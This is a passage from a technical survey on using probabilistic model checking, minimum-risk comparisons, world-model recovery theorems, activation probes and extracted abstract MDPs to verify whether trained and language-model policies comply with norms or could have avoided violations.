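### Language models as policies

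The same procedure works for a language model if something translates states into text and text into actions. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, use an encoder I that turns a state into a prompt, the model f, and a parser O that extracts an action from the reply:

π(s) = O(f(I(s))).

The result applies to all three parts together. In a taxi task, for example, the prompt gave the model the taxi's position, its remaining fuel and the location of the petrol station, but left out the passenger. The experiments compared five small open models with networks trained by reinforcement learning, using three tasks. The table gives the probability of each bad outcome.

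| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls through the ice | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

The ice task, Frozen Lake, uses a four-by-four grid with four holes. The agent starts in one corner and should reach the opposite one. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.33 and otherwise slips to one side. Mistral achieves its seemingly excellent score of 0 by never leaving the top row. Its chain contains only four states and ten transitions, which is possible only if the model answers "up" in every square of that row. The edge of the grid blocks the upward moves, and slipping only carries the agent left and right, so it never reaches a hole or the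 goal.

All five models ran on a single computer with 16 GB of memory set aside for the checks, and the prompts were not optimised, so the scores are weak evidence of how larger or newer models would perform. The long running times are more likely to persist, because the tool needs a reply for every reachable state. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, took over four hours to cover the 17 states of the ice task.

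Fixed random seeds made each model give the same reply to the same prompt. The check therefore covers only one sampled reply per state, whereas a deployed model that samples a new reply each time is a randomising policy. Verifying that policy would require the probabilities of its replies, which the software running the models did not provide. The Crazy Climber result illustrates how much the verification results for a fixed policy and a randomising one can differ.

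### What the chain leaves out

Suppose one town has both of the courier's routes and another has only the short one. A courier that always takes the short route has the same induced chain in both towns, with a 0.1 probability of entering the protected area. A safer route exists only in the first town. Since the chains are identical, no calculation on them can establish whether the risk was avoidable.

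A courier that chooses each route half the time enters the area with probability 0.06. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides which road a gate at the depot opens, and the courier takes the open road. This courier makes no choice, but its chain is again the same as the randomising courier's.

Gross and Spieker's two-step construction loses the distinction between choice and chance only in the second step. In the reduced MDP from the first step, the randomising courier still has the two routes as separate actions, whereas the gated courier has a single action with two outcomes. Keeping the reduced MDP would therefore preserve the distinction without extra computation. It would still omit any action to which the policy gives probability zero, so for a courier that always takes the short route, it would leave out the other route, which is the relevant alternative.

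### Comparing the policy with its alternatives

The remedy is to keep the full MDP and compute a second figure from it, the lowest probability that any policy achieves. Placing the policy's own probability beside the minimum separates the four cases:

| Situation | Courier's policy | Probability of entering | Minimum over all policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the short route exists | short route | 0.1 | 0.1 |
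| Both routes exist | short route | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Both routes exist | each route half the time | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| A gate picks the route by coin toss | drive down the open road | 0.06 | 0.06 |

If the norm sets a bound of 0.05, all four couriers exceed it. The two that were free to choose their route could have complied, because the minimum was 0.02. The other two could not, so by "ought implies can" they had no obligation to comply.

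This comparison of risks does not establish that the other route would have avoided a particular entry. Suppose the courier took the short route and entered the area. The MDP is the same whether fog is the only hazard, as in the earlier example, or the hazards on the two routes are independent. In the first case, a fifth of such entries happen in heavy fog, when the long route would also have led into the area. In the second, only one entry in 50 would also have happened on the long route.

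If the minimum probability of reaching the forbidden states is zero, this supports the stronger claim that the agent had a strategy that guaranteed compliance. In a finite MDP, a policy that reaches those states with probability zero has no path to them. A single action guaranteed compliance only if the maximum probability of reaching them after that action is also zero. Otherwise the guarantee depended on later choices, as with a strategic ought.

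For the three bridges, the minimum probability of a failure is zero, so the network's 0.0355 is entirely avoidable from the start of the 20 years. The minimum is also zero for falling into poor condition and for using up the budget, but it may take a different policy to achieve each one. For example, keeping every bridge out of poor condition might require spending the whole budget. Showing that the agent could have satisfied several norms together requires checking them together. The minimum also changes as events unfold, since a failure that the agent could have prevented in year 5 may be unavoidable by year 15. Evaluating a particular decision therefore requires calculating the minimum from the state in which the agent made it.

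COOL-MC can also replace one action with another throughout a policy and check the result. When Gross replaced all minor maintenance with major maintenance, the probability of exhausting the budget rose from about 1 in a million to 22 in a million. This test includes actions the policy did not take, but it makes the same substitution everywhere, so it can miss a better alternative at a single choice point.

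In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) has a language model write a network's weights directly, without training. Storm then checks the resulting policy, and Gross compares the result with the minimum and maximum over all policies. Two language models wrote networks for three tasks, and all 18 networks achieved the best possible probability on the first attempt. On the ice grid, the highest probability of reaching the goal is 0.822, so an agent that fails in 17.8 per cent of its runs is doing as well as any agent could, which cannot be determined from the failure rate alone.

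The study also tested how well a policy's agreement with the optimal actions predicts its success. Two networks for a taxi task chose an optimal action in only 39 per cent of the states, yet they completed both jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes lay in states that didn't affect the outcome. In another experiment, the taxi had to complete both jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1. The language model then revised the weights, which raised the agreement with optimal actions from 37.9 to 98.4 per cent but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. A few wrong actions can cause such a failure if the taxi always reaches the states where it takes them. Agreement with optimal actions is therefore a poor test of whether an agent complies with a norm over time.

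### Which alternatives count

The minimum risk depends on which policies one includes. On the ice grid, the network trained by reinforcement learning falls in with probability 0.18. If one includes every policy, the minimum is zero, since an agent can stay in the top row as Mistral's did. If one includes only the policies with the best chance of reaching the goal, the minimum is 0.178, so practically none of the network's risk was avoidable. The courier could likewise avoid all risk by never leaving the depot, if the model gave it that option. Someone has to decide whether giving up the task is a reasonable alternative, because the mathematics does not determine this.

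Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, make this decision explicitly. They study a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the car's view. When they compute the minimum and maximum probabilities of a collision, they exclude policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because otherwise the car would compare badly with one that hardly moves.

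They call the gap between the maximum and the minimum the "scope of agency". (*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) extends it from reaching a set of states to satisfying a formula.) The "intention-quotient" then locates the policy within this gap:

ρ = (P_policy − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

The quotient is 1 for a policy that makes the event as likely as possible and 0 for one that makes it as unlikely as possible. For the courier, the scope is 0.08, and the quotient is 1 for the short route, 0 for the long route and 0.5 for the equal mix.

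In the recorded accident, the car had an average quotient of 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18, so the car had little influence on the outcome. Cano Córdoba and colleagues require a scope of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion, so they varied how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. With 20 variations added, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the scope reached 0.50. They concluded that there was evidence that the car intended to hit the pedestrian.

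The numbers are better evidence of avoidable risk than of intention. Suppose the short route entered the protected area with probability 0.9 instead of 0.1. A courier that took this route to save time would have a quotient of 1 and a scope of 0.88, and the method would report evidence that the courier intended to enter, even though its wish to save time fully explained the choice. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no access to the agent's beliefs and provides only incomplete evidence of intention.

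Computing the minimum also requires the full MDP instead of a small chain. The full bridge MDP has over 220 times as many transitions as the chain for the failure query, and *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) notes that computing an optimal policy by model checking becomes infeasible for larger MDPs. However, the exact minimum isn't needed to show that a risk was avoidable, since one policy with a lower probability is enough and checking it takes only a second chain. Showing that a risk was unavoidable is harder because it requires ruling out every alternative policy.

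### Continuous states

Incremental construction works only if the policy reaches finitely many states, which is unrealistic for a car whose position and speed vary continuously. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group the states into regions and compute bounds on the probability of each action within each region. They split a region if its bounds are too far apart. The result is an interval MDP, in which each transition has a range of probabilities. They prove that, for any fixed number of steps, the highest failure probability in this interval MDP is an upper bound on the policy's true failure probability.

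Suppose the courier's network takes the short route with a probability q that varies with visibility, from 0.3 to 0.5 over some range. The probability of entering the protected area is 0.02 + 0.08q, which lies between 0.044 and 0.06. The upper bound of 0.06 does not prove that the courier stays within the 0.05 limit. If the visibility range is split at the point where q equals 0.37, the upper bound for the part with lower q is 0.0496, which proves compliance there.

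The size and shape of the regions into which the states are divided can affect the computed bound as much as the policy does. For a car following another over seven steps, Bacci and Parker's upper bounds on the probability of a collision ranged from 0.031 to 0.62, depending on the settings. The tightest bound took two and a half hours to compute. For keeping a pendulum upright, they obtained a bound of 0.057, but only over six steps. A low bound proves that a policy is unlikely to fail within that many steps, but a high one may only mean that the regions were too coarse. The method gives no guaranteed lower bound on the probability of failure, so it cannot establish that a policy is riskier than an alternative.

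The interval MDP also has "actions", each standing for a part of a region in which the true state may lie. These actions represent the analyst's uncertainty, so the minimum over them does not show what the agent could have done.

In Bacci and Parker's model, a failure was avoidable if its probability from the starting state was below 1. This follows because the environment is deterministic and all the randomness comes from the policy. At least one sequence of actions from that state therefore avoids failure for the whole period, and only the agent's choices separate it from the others. The same inference is not valid for the courier, whose risk comes partly from the road.

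### The hand-written model

All these methods assume a correct model of the environment. Its author specifies the available actions, their outcomes, the probabilities and the labels, while the network only chooses among the actions. A mistake in the model can therefore change the verdict even if the network stays the same.

Judgements about avoidability are especially vulnerable to such mistakes. Suppose the long route actually leads into the protected area with probability 0.12 instead of 0.02. The short route is then the safest option, and the courier that always takes it runs no avoidable risk. The courier's induced chain and delivery record remain the same. Monitoring the courier can reveal errors in the short route's probability but not in the long route's, because the courier never takes the long route.

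Volk and colleagues explain that Storm can compute with ranges when the exact probabilities are unknown. If the short route's probability lies between 0.08 and 0.12 and the long route's between 0.01 and 0.04, the long route is safer whatever the true values are. If the ranges overlapped, they would not settle which route is safer.

The bridge study used artificial deterioration rates, so Gross cautions against relying on its absolute figures, but he suggests that unwanted behavior found in such a model may still carry over to similar environments. In one experiment that partly supports this, he altered the network's input so that the date always appeared to fall in the last four years of the plan, and the failure probability rose from 0.0355 to 0.075. The network had apparently learned to neglect maintenance near the end, when later failures no longer reduce its reward. This dependence on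 the date is a property of the network, although the number of failures it causes still depends on the deterioration rates.

### The cost of memory

COOL-MC also assumes that the policy has no memory. It queries the network once per state and records the action it outputs, which is correct only if the network always outputs the same action in that state. Suppose the courier takes the short route on its first delivery and the long route on its second. The probability of at least one entry in two deliveries is 1 − 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.118. A tool that treated both visits to the depot as the same state would record the short route for both and compute 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19.

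The standard solution is to make the memory part of the state. The alternating courier then has two depot states, "short route next" and "long route next", and its policy is memoryless again. If the memory can take μ different values, checking the policy takes about μ times as much computation, according to Cano Córdoba and colleagues. The bridge model already includes such memory, since its states record the year and the remaining budget.

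The chain stays a manageable size if the policy remembers only a little. If the policy also remembers the previous state, the chain needs one state for each pair of consecutive states, and there are at most as many such pairs as transitions. A chain like the bridge network's would have about eight times as many states. But an agent that remembers everything never returns to the same combination of state and memory, so its chain is the full tree. This applies to language-model agents that read their whole transcript before each action, so the checks on memoryless language models do not cover them.

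The minimum over all policies is less affected. Gross points out that for PCTL's "eventually" and "until" formulas, some memoryless policy achieves the lowest probability, so policies with memory would not lower it further. Memory becomes necessary for the minimum when the norm refers to the past. If the courier must take the long route after promising to do so, the state has to record whether the courier made the promise, which can double the size of the MDP. Each further promise that the norm depends on can double it again.

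## Whether a policy network represents the alternatives it rejects

To judge whether the courier could have avoided a violation, an evaluator needed a hand-written model of the route the courier rejected. If the policy network represented that route's outcomes, an evaluator might be able to read them from the network instead.

### What the output contains

If the courier's network randomises, it might output a probability of 0.7 for the short route and 0.3 for the long one. This output lists two options but not where they lead. A listed option may also be unavailable, as with the repairs that exceeded the bridge network's budget.

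Other networks output an estimate of each action's expected value, a single number that combines all the action's consequences. With a loss of 150 for entering the protected area, the short route was worth 67.5. A three-step route that enters the area with probability 0.04 would be worth 72.9 − 0.04 × 0.9 × 150, which is also 67.5. The short route exceeds the 0.05 bound and the three-step route stays within it, so one cannot tell from an action's value whether it would comply.

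### Recovering probabilities from choices between goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that behaviour alone can reveal what follows an action, provided the agent is good at enough different goals. Their agents are goal-conditioned, meaning the policy receives a goal as well as the history so far. A simple goal requires some state or action now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine simple goals into a sequence or let the agent choose between sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability.

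The proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose the courier can return to the depot after every trip and has a green lamp and a red one. The evaluator sets it this goal: either flash green and then make 20 trips by the short route with at most k entries into the protected area, or flash red and then make 20 such trips with more than k entries. The first flash reveals which half of the goal the courier is pursuing. The evaluator then raises k step by step:

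1. With k = 0, the green half succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰ = 0.12, so an optimal courier flashes red.
2. With k = 1, the green half succeeds with probability 0.39, so the courier still flashes red.
3. With k = 2, the green half succeeds with probability 0.68, so the courier switches to green.
4. Dividing the switching point by the number of trips gives 2/20 = 0.1, the true probability of entering.

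The switch comes at the median number of entries, which is within one of 20 times the true probability, so more trips give a finer estimate. The courier never has to make the trips, because the evaluator needs only the courier's first action.

The same method works for the long route. With 100 trips, an optimal courier switches at k = 2, which gives the correct probability of 0.02. The evaluator can learn the risk of a route that the courier never takes on ordinary deliveries and that its induced Markov chain omits. Because each estimate is for a particular action, the method also distinguishes the courier's choices from chance outcomes. The evaluator must still supply the labels and state the goals in terms of the protected area.

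An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. Richens and colleagues bound the resulting error in the estimate P̂ of a true probability P:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The bound falls as the goals get deeper, even for an agent that often fails, but it is weak for rare outcomes. At depth 20 with a failure rate of 0.05, an estimate of zero is compatible with any true probability up to just under 0.1, so it cannot establish that an action guarantees compliance. Deeper goals can still show that one action is riskier than another.

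The result depends on goals that span more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next step, its policy cannot be used to bound any single transition probability. If the goal is to avoid the protected area at the next step, an optimal courier takes the long route whether its risk is 0.02 or 0.09. This choice ranks the two routes by risk, so it can support the claim that the short route carried avoidable risk, but it cannot establish whether the long route would have met the 0.05 bound.

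In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful bound. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their error fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the goal depth. The method may therefore work under weaker conditions than the theorem requires.

### Certifying single transitions

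A failure rate that must hold for all goals is hard to achieve, because one weakness can break it. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that any deterministic, memoryless policy that is not optimal will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. The proof repeats a goal at which the agent is imperfect. If the agent succeeds 95 per cent as often as the best policy, then on a goal that requires 14 such successes in a row it succeeds only 0.95¹⁴, or about 49 per cent, as often. This result is consistent with the earlier theorem, which fixes a maximum depth and needs only n particular goals for its proof.

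Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. Their either-or goals require a given outcome to occur exactly r times or exactly r + 1 times in n trials. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is at most δ, each of its choices narrows the range in which the true probability can lie. The estimate is (r + 0.5)/(n + 1), where r is the point at which the agent first prefers the lower count. For δ below 0.5, the error is at most

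1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ/(1 − 2δ) × P(1 − P).

With n = 20, a failure rate of 0.05 and a true probability of 0.3, the first term is 1/(2 × 21 × 0.9) = 0.026 and the second is 0.05/0.9 × 0.21 = 0.012. The estimate is therefore within about 0.04 of the true probability. An optimal agent would switch at r = 6, which gives an estimate of 6.5/21 = 0.31.

The theorem describes n as the goal depth, but the proof uses it as the number of trials. Each trial adds two sub-goals, so 20 trials require goals of depth 41. At that depth, the bound from Richens and colleagues is 0.105, which is still much looser than the newer bound. But the newer bound's second term does not shrink with more trials, so with these values the older bound becomes tighter at a depth of about 3,000.

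The algorithm needs the true probability of each transition as an input. It works out the range of probabilities implied by the agent's choices and issues a certificate if the true probability lies inside it. Lu and colleagues suggest obtaining this probability from a simulator, logged data or targeted measurements. But an evaluator who already knows the risk of the long route can put it into an MDP and, without consulting the agent, compute whether a violation was avoidable. The certificate adds only that the agent's choices are consistent with the real risk. That might help to judge whether the courier was reckless, although Richens and colleagues caution that their own theorem does not establish what an agent knows.

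Without an outside check, an evaluator who assumes that an agent is competent can infer a false model from its behaviour. Suppose that, on some 20-step goals, the best policy always succeeds and the agent succeeds less than half the time. A proof by Lu and colleagues implies that any model in which this agent appears competent, with a failure rate of only 0.05, must assign more than 0.01 of probability to the wrong next states after some action.

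In one experiment, an agent moved through a maze of 625 cells. It reliably fetched a key and opened a door when the researchers placed them at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent planned its route using a table of transition probabilities compiled from random walks. The experiment therefore recovered information from a model the researchers had built into the agent, and did not test whether a trained network forms such a model by itself.

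### Agents outside the theorems

Both theorems assume a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Many important norms concern irreversible events, which this assumption excludes. An agent cannot kill the same person 20 times, so an evaluator cannot use these repeated-trial goals to estimate the probability that an action kills. The courier's risk fits the theorems only because the courier can return from the protected area and try again.

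The agent must also take goals as input. A network trained only to maintain three bridges has a single fixed objective, so an evaluator cannot offer it a choice between goals. Language models take goals in words, but the environments they act in, such as websites, rarely have a short list of states.

The requirement of a deterministic policy is easier to relax. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to randomising policies with failure rates below one half, and to agents that observe only part of their environment. For a randomising policy, the evaluator checks which of the two opening actions is more probable. The resulting bound is looser, at about 0.20 for 20 trials with the same failure rate and true probability.

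Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorems establish only that the policy determines the probabilities. They would also apply to a lookup table that lists the right action for every goal and history. Researchers have to examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, to find out whether it represents possible futures and uses them.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

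In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban without a built-in model of the game or a search procedure. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the network updates these numbers three times before each move.

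The researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from the network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both could also predict "never". They did far better than similar probes given only the board, which suggests that the network had already computed much of the answer. The predictions for all squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers kept the player still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra updates, the decoded routes predicted the player's later moves more accurately.

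A probe can also detect information that the network does not use, so Bush and colleagues altered the activations. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They added the probe's "never" pattern to the squares on the short route and a direction to the first square of the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent then solved by the long route, with random patterns of similar strength for comparison.

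| Route altered | Pattern added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | from trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's | random | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's | from trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's | random | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The results for random patterns varied widely, but the trained patterns did better in every layer. This is good evidence that the decoded plans influence the agent's moves. An evaluator could check such a plan against a norm about a single history before the agent carries it out.

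### What happens to a rejected plan

The evidence about rejected plans is much weaker. The probes were trained on what the player went on to do and give only one output per square, so they decode a single plan rather than a set of alternatives and their outcomes.

Some alternatives appear briefly while the network is still computing. In one level, the first decoded plan pushed a box down a short corridor towards a target. The box would have blocked the corridor and left the player unable to finish the level. After further updates, the decoded plan took a longer route that worked. Bush and colleagues interpret this as evaluation, in which the network forms a plan, detects that it is infeasible and replaces it.

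That interpretation is plausible, but the first plan could also have been a rough guess that later updates corrected without the network predicting the blocked corridor. In either case, the final decoded plan contains neither the rejected route nor the reason it would fail. The evidence is also limited to selected examples from levels designed to make plans easy to see, with no count of how often such replacements happen.

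The altered levels are more informative on this point. The researchers marked only the first square of the long route, and the agent found the rest. The network could therefore work out an alternative once they had suppressed its preferred route. An evaluator might be able to use this to generate a history that begins with an action the agent did not take. But Sokoban is deterministic, so a fixed sequence of moves produces only one history. The courier's long route has at least two possible outcomes, and a single history would contain only one of them.

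### Planning in language models

Research on language models has focused on how to tell planning from predictability. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that a probe could predict many future outputs of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting by twos requires no planning. It therefore proposes a causal test. A model that represents "Austin" before writing "is Austin" counts as planning backward only if that representation also causes it to write "is".

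*Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes between finding information compatible with a plan, which probes can do, and showing that the model uses it, which requires activation patching. Patching replaces activations with those from another run to see whether the output changes.

Predictability can also vary greatly within one task. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) measured how much of the variation in future tokens (pieces of text) could be predicted from the activations of a Llama and a Qwen model. In a random generation task, this share fell sharply for tokens further ahead, but as the context grew, it rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama and almost 1 for Qwen. The increase could reflect planning, but it could also reflect the continuation of a pattern already in the context.

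These studies probe for the output that a model goes on to produce. Finding rejected alternatives would require probes trained on the outcomes of actions the model did not take. In Sokoban, for example, researchers could copy the game at a choice point, force a different first move and let the agent play on. They could then train a probe to predict the result of that move from the activations in the original game. If this probe did better than one given only the board and the forced move, the network would contain information about where the untaken action led. To test whether that information influenced the decision, researchers could alter it and check whether the agent chose differently.

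## Extracting an abstract model from a network

An evaluator can build a small explicit model from a network's behaviour and run a model checker on it, instead of searching the network's activations for possible futures. Some extracted models describe only the policy, some only its environment, and some both.

### Finite machines from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. A finite automaton also reads one item at a time, but its state is always one of a short list. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) uses the L* algorithm to extract automata from networks that accept or reject strings. L* learns an automaton through two kinds of query. The first is whether a certain string is acceptable, which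 is answered by running the network on it. The second is whether the current automaton is correct. To answer this, the method groups the hidden states into regions and compares the network's moves between regions with the automaton's moves between states. A mismatch means either that the automaton is wrong about some string or that a region needs splitting.

*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Greydanus and Fern, 2018) extracts finite-state machines from policies. The method rounds hidden states and observations to discrete codes and records which code follows which. A machine with three memory states and ten observation codes played the video game Pong perfectly.

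Such a machine preserves how the policy responds to a sequence of observations, but it does not contain the probabilities of what follows each action, so by itself it cannot support even a probability bound. It does limit how much the policy's memory enlarges the MDP it is combined with. A policy with three memory states at most triples the MDP's size. In 2020, Carr, Jansen and Topcu used rounded hidden states to verify recurrent policies in discrete environments.

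The labels in such a combination come from the MDP, because the memory states have none. Simplifying the machine can remove distinctions needed to evaluate a norm. If the courier drives straight ahead both inside the protected area and on the road beside it, the smallest machine with the same behaviour may use one state for both places.

### Tables built from recorded runs

Recorded runs can supply the missing environment. Shrestha, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *DeepAveragers*, compile them into a table called a DAC-MDP, short for "Deep Averagers with Costs". Each record contains a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The method has four steps:

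1. Turn every recorded state into a vector, for example the activations in the last hidden layer of a trained network.
2. For each state and each action, find the k records in which the agent took that action in the most similar states.
3. Give each of the k recorded next states a probability of 1/k. Set the reward to the average over the k records of r − C·d, where r is the recorded reward, d the distance to the record and C a chosen cost.
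4. Find the best policy by value iteration.

The table is finite even though the vectors are continuous, because only recorded next states can follow an action. A program running on graphics processors can solve tables with millions of states. The cartpole table on which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas checked obligations was a DAC-MDP.

The table lists outcomes for every action in every state, including actions that the policy never takes there. The outcomes for those actions may come from other states. For example, if the records contain no trip by the long route from the courier's depot, the table uses the outcomes of long routes from other depots.

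The cost C discourages a planner from relying on such borrowed outcomes. Shrestha and colleagues tested it on cartpole with three datasets of 100,000 records each. Without it, the policies were extremely poor on all three. With a very high cost, the planner stayed close to the recorded behaviour, which worked only when a well-trained policy had produced the records.

The penalty for poorly supported actions does not protect a model checker's results, because it changes only the reward and PCTL formulas do not refer to rewards. An evaluator could instead send these actions to a state labelled "unknown", then compute each probability twice, counting "unknown" first as a violation and then as compliance, to see whether the missing data could change the verdict.

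A small k also makes the transition probabilities coarse. With equal weights and k = 5 (the setting in most of the experiments), every probability is a multiple of 0.2, so the table cannot represent the courier's 0.1 risk on the short route. There is a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that none of five independent records includes an entry into the protected area, and the table then shows the short route as free of risk. A larger k gives finer probabilities but brings in less similar states.

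Shrestha and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the computed policy's value is at least

V* − 2(L · d_max + Q_max · ε) / (1 − γ).

V* is the best achievable value, L limits how quickly values change with distance, and Q_max is the highest value in the table. The error ε comes from having only k samples and depends on δ. d_max is the largest average distance between any state-action pair and its k nearest records. The bound therefore covers untaken actions, but a single action without nearby records can make it useless. The bound also concerns total reward, so it does not limit the error in the probability of entering the protected area.

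DAC-MDPs have no labels, but an evaluator can easily add them if the log kept enough information. Each state is a recorded situation, so an evaluator with the courier's logged positions can mark the states in the protected area. To check a particular network, the evaluator can query it in the recorded situations, as COOL-MC does.

### Auto-encoded MDPs

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, use one to turn an unknown environment with continuous states into a finite MDP. The policy can come from any reinforcement-learning method:

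1. The trained policy acts in the environment, and a program stores the states, actions, rewards and next states.
2. An encoder turns each state into a string of bits. Some bits copy the state's labels, and the encoder learns the rest.
3. If the actions are continuous, a second encoder assigns each one to a small set of latent actions.
4. Other networks learn to predict the next code and the reward from the current code and action.
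5. A new policy, which receives only the codes, learns to imitate the original. This is the distilled policy.
6. The distilled policy acts in the environment, and the program measures how far the model's predictions are from what happens.

The output is an explicit latent MDP, a distilled policy and two measured errors, called local losses. For cartpole, each latent state is a nine-bit code, which gives 512 states. Three of the bits mark an unsafe cart position, an unsafe pole angle and the end of an episode.

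Copying the labels gives a model checker facts that a norm can use, but someone still has to define the labels. In cartpole, a formula marks the pole's angle as unsafe at 0.15 radians or more. If a later norm depends on a fact that has no bit of its own, such as whether the courier is passing a school, states that differ in that fact may share a code. The evaluator would then have to add a bit and retrain the encoder.

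The 2021 method fits the model by maximising a lower bound on the likelihood of the recorded runs. Training tends to collapse, giving every state the same code, and preventing this required extra penalties and carefully timed training phases. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) replaced the likelihood with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The new objective penalises both wrong predictions of the next code and differences between the situations the original policy visits and those the distilled policy visits in the model. The new method avoids the collapse and distils policies up to 10 times faster.

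The newer model also predicts the bits jointly, by predicting them one after another and letting each depend on the earlier ones. In an example from the 2023 paper, an agent next reaches either a goal or an unsafe state, each with probability 0.5. A model that predicts the "goal" and "unsafe" bits independently gives probability 0.25 to a state that is both, although no such state exists.

### Why the models should be close in bisimulation

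An abstract model can match a network's histories and their frequencies and still misjudge the risk along the way, just as it can misjudge whether a violation was avoidable. Suppose the courier always takes the short route in two towns. In the first, fog may come down at the end of the road, so the courier's risk of entering the protected area is 0.1 for the whole drive. In the second, the fog has already settled on some roads. The courier turns into a foggy road with probability 0.1 and is then certain to enter the area, and otherwise it is certain not to. If no label records fog, both towns produce the same labelled histories with the same frequencies.

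Now take a norm against driving into a position where the risk is above 0.2:

P≥1 [X P≤0.2 [F protected]].

The courier complies in the first town and violates the norm in the second.

Bisimulation distinguishes the two towns. It relates two states only if they have the same labels and, for each action, the same probability of moving into each group of related states. The road in the first town leads into the area with probability 0.1, while each road in the second does so with probability 0 or 1. The first town's road is therefore not related to any road in the second, and the two towns' depots are not related to each other either. Two bisimilar states satisfy the same PCTL formulas, so a model checker's answers about one also hold for the other.

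A learned model is never exactly bisimilar to its environment, so Delgrange and colleagues use a distance between states instead. For a fixed policy, the distance between two states is the largest difference in their values for any property in a discounted temporal logic, which weights an event at step t by γᵗ. Bisimilar states have distance 0, and states with different labels have the maximum distance, 1.

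A small distance preserves these values approximately, but it can still change whether a formula with a threshold holds. If the true discounted risk is 0.049, a model with an error of 0.002 may give 0.051 and fail a bound of 0.05. A verdict is therefore reliable only if the gap between the value and the threshold is at least as large as the distance. Formulas with one threshold inside another, like the norm about foggy roads, need such a gap at each threshold.

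### The bound and the measurements

The transition loss measures the model's error over a single step:

L_P = average over (s, a) of TV(true distribution of the next code, predicted distribution).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of codes. If the model predicts a 0.14 risk on the short route instead of 0.1, its error there is 0.04. For properties of labels, Delgrange and colleagues prove that

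average distance between a state and its code ≤ γL_P / (1 − γ).

If the model predicts single steps well, the distilled policy behaves similarly in the environment and in the model. The factor γ/(1 − γ) = γ + γ² + γ³ + … appears because errors can recur at every later step, and it equals 99 at γ = 0.99. When the properties include rewards, the bound in the 2023 paper is (L_R + γL_P)/(1 − γ), where L_R is the average error in the predicted reward.

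The theorem assumes that the agent keeps returning to the same states. Tasks with a definite end satisfy this if a restart counts as part of the environment, so the method can handle irreversible events within an episode.

The following table gives the results Delgrange and colleagues report for five standard control tasks at γ = 0.99, along with the bound calculated from the losses.

| Task | Latent states | Reward loss | Transition loss | Bound on average distance | Discounted failure probability |
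|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.005 | 0.400 | 40 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.014 | 0.382 | 39 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.649 | 68 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.021 | 0.131 | 15 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.027 | 0.540 | 56 | 0.035 |

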